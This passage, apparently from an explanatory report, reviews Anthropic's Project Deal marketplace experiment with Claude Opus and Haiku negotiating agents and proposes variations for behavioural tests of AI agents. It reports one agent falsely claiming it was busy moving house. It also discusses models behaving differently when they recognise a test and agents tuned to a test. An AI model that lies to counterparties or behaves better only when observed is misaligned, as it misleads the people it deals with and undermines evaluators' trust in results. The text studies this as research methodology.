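| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

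The average price was $20.05, so the gaps of $2.68 and $2.45 are about 12 to 13 percent of a typical sale. Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

These estimates compare prices only for items that sold, and Anthropic notes that this could exaggerate the advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Only two markets included both models, and agents in the same market compete for the same goods, so their results are not fully independent.

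Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). But if the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

Twenty-eight people had Opus, the better negotiator, in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. The 95 percent interval for the share who preferred Opus's results is about 42 to 76 percent, so we can't rule out that most people would prefer them.

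The larger model got better terms, as the larger models usually did among Tabacof and Joglekar's untrained sellers in the laboratory. The prices for a lab-grown ruby also fit the laboratory evidence on ambitious opening offers. Opus listed the ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku listed it at $40 and accepted $35.

The results on instructions are harder to reconcile with the large prompt effects in the laboratory. Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no clear effect on whether items sold or how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Anthropic acknowledges a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that prompting strategies do affect agents' performance. Participants chose their own instructions, so differences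 between the people or their goods could have hidden an effect.

No small open-weight model took part in the market. Every agent was a Claude model, so the results don't show how Haiku would do against another developer's agents. The buyers and sellers were colleagues who had volunteered and knew they would meet to exchange the goods, so they had less reason to cheat than strangers would.

The published results include no measure of lying or trust over repeated deals. One agent falsely claimed that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic attributes this to the model playing the part of a person online. The claim brought no obvious advantage, so it isn't clear evidence of strategic deception.

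### How to make the tests more informative

An experimenter can answer many of these objections by also running a few variations of the test. The table lists variations for the invented trust task, in which a model sends coins to a partner that promises to return two of every three.

| Concern | Change to the task | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The partner can't react | Add models from other developers and a partner trained to keep as many coins as possible | The model does well against the program but loses most of its coins to the trained partner |
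| The model knows the game | Change the payoffs and describe the choice as an advance payment to a supplier | The model stops adjusting to the partner's record |
| The model recognises a test | Put the same choice inside a longer office task | The model keeps more promises when the prompt mentions a game |
| The wording supplies the cooperation | Use several layouts, with and without an instruction to cooperate | Transfers change greatly with the layout |
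| The model is confused | Ask it to calculate what each choice would earn | It sends many coins but can't work out the payoffs |
| The designers have tuned the agent to the test | Keep some stories and partners hidden until the end | The score drops sharply on the hidden versions |

The number of games needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ye and colleagues' audit used three layouts, three game descriptions and four kinds of record, which make 36 different prompts. With five partners and 30 games for each pairing of prompt and partner, a full test would take 5,400 games per model.

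An experimenter can run fewer games by choosing the settings at random for each one. If 150 games are split evenly between two layouts, comparing the two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a little over 20 percentage points. That would be enough to catch changes as large as those in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison could still miss an effect that appears only with certain partners, so the experimenter should also run games with the combinations most likely to occur in actual use.

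Ye and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes to the prompt should affect a model's behavior. A model has good reason to send fewer coins when told that it is playing the last round, so a drop there helps define when a finding applies. If the model sends far fewer coins when a paragraph is changed into a list, that suggests the finding depends on how the researchers wrote the prompt.

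Experimenters testing a model that will bargain on someone's behalf can also use Project Deal's design. Each user would get the small model in one market and a larger model or a simple rule in another, but the experimenters would carry out the deals from only one market. Assigning the agents at random would make the comparison fair, and including agents from several developers would address one of the limitations of Anthropic's experiment.
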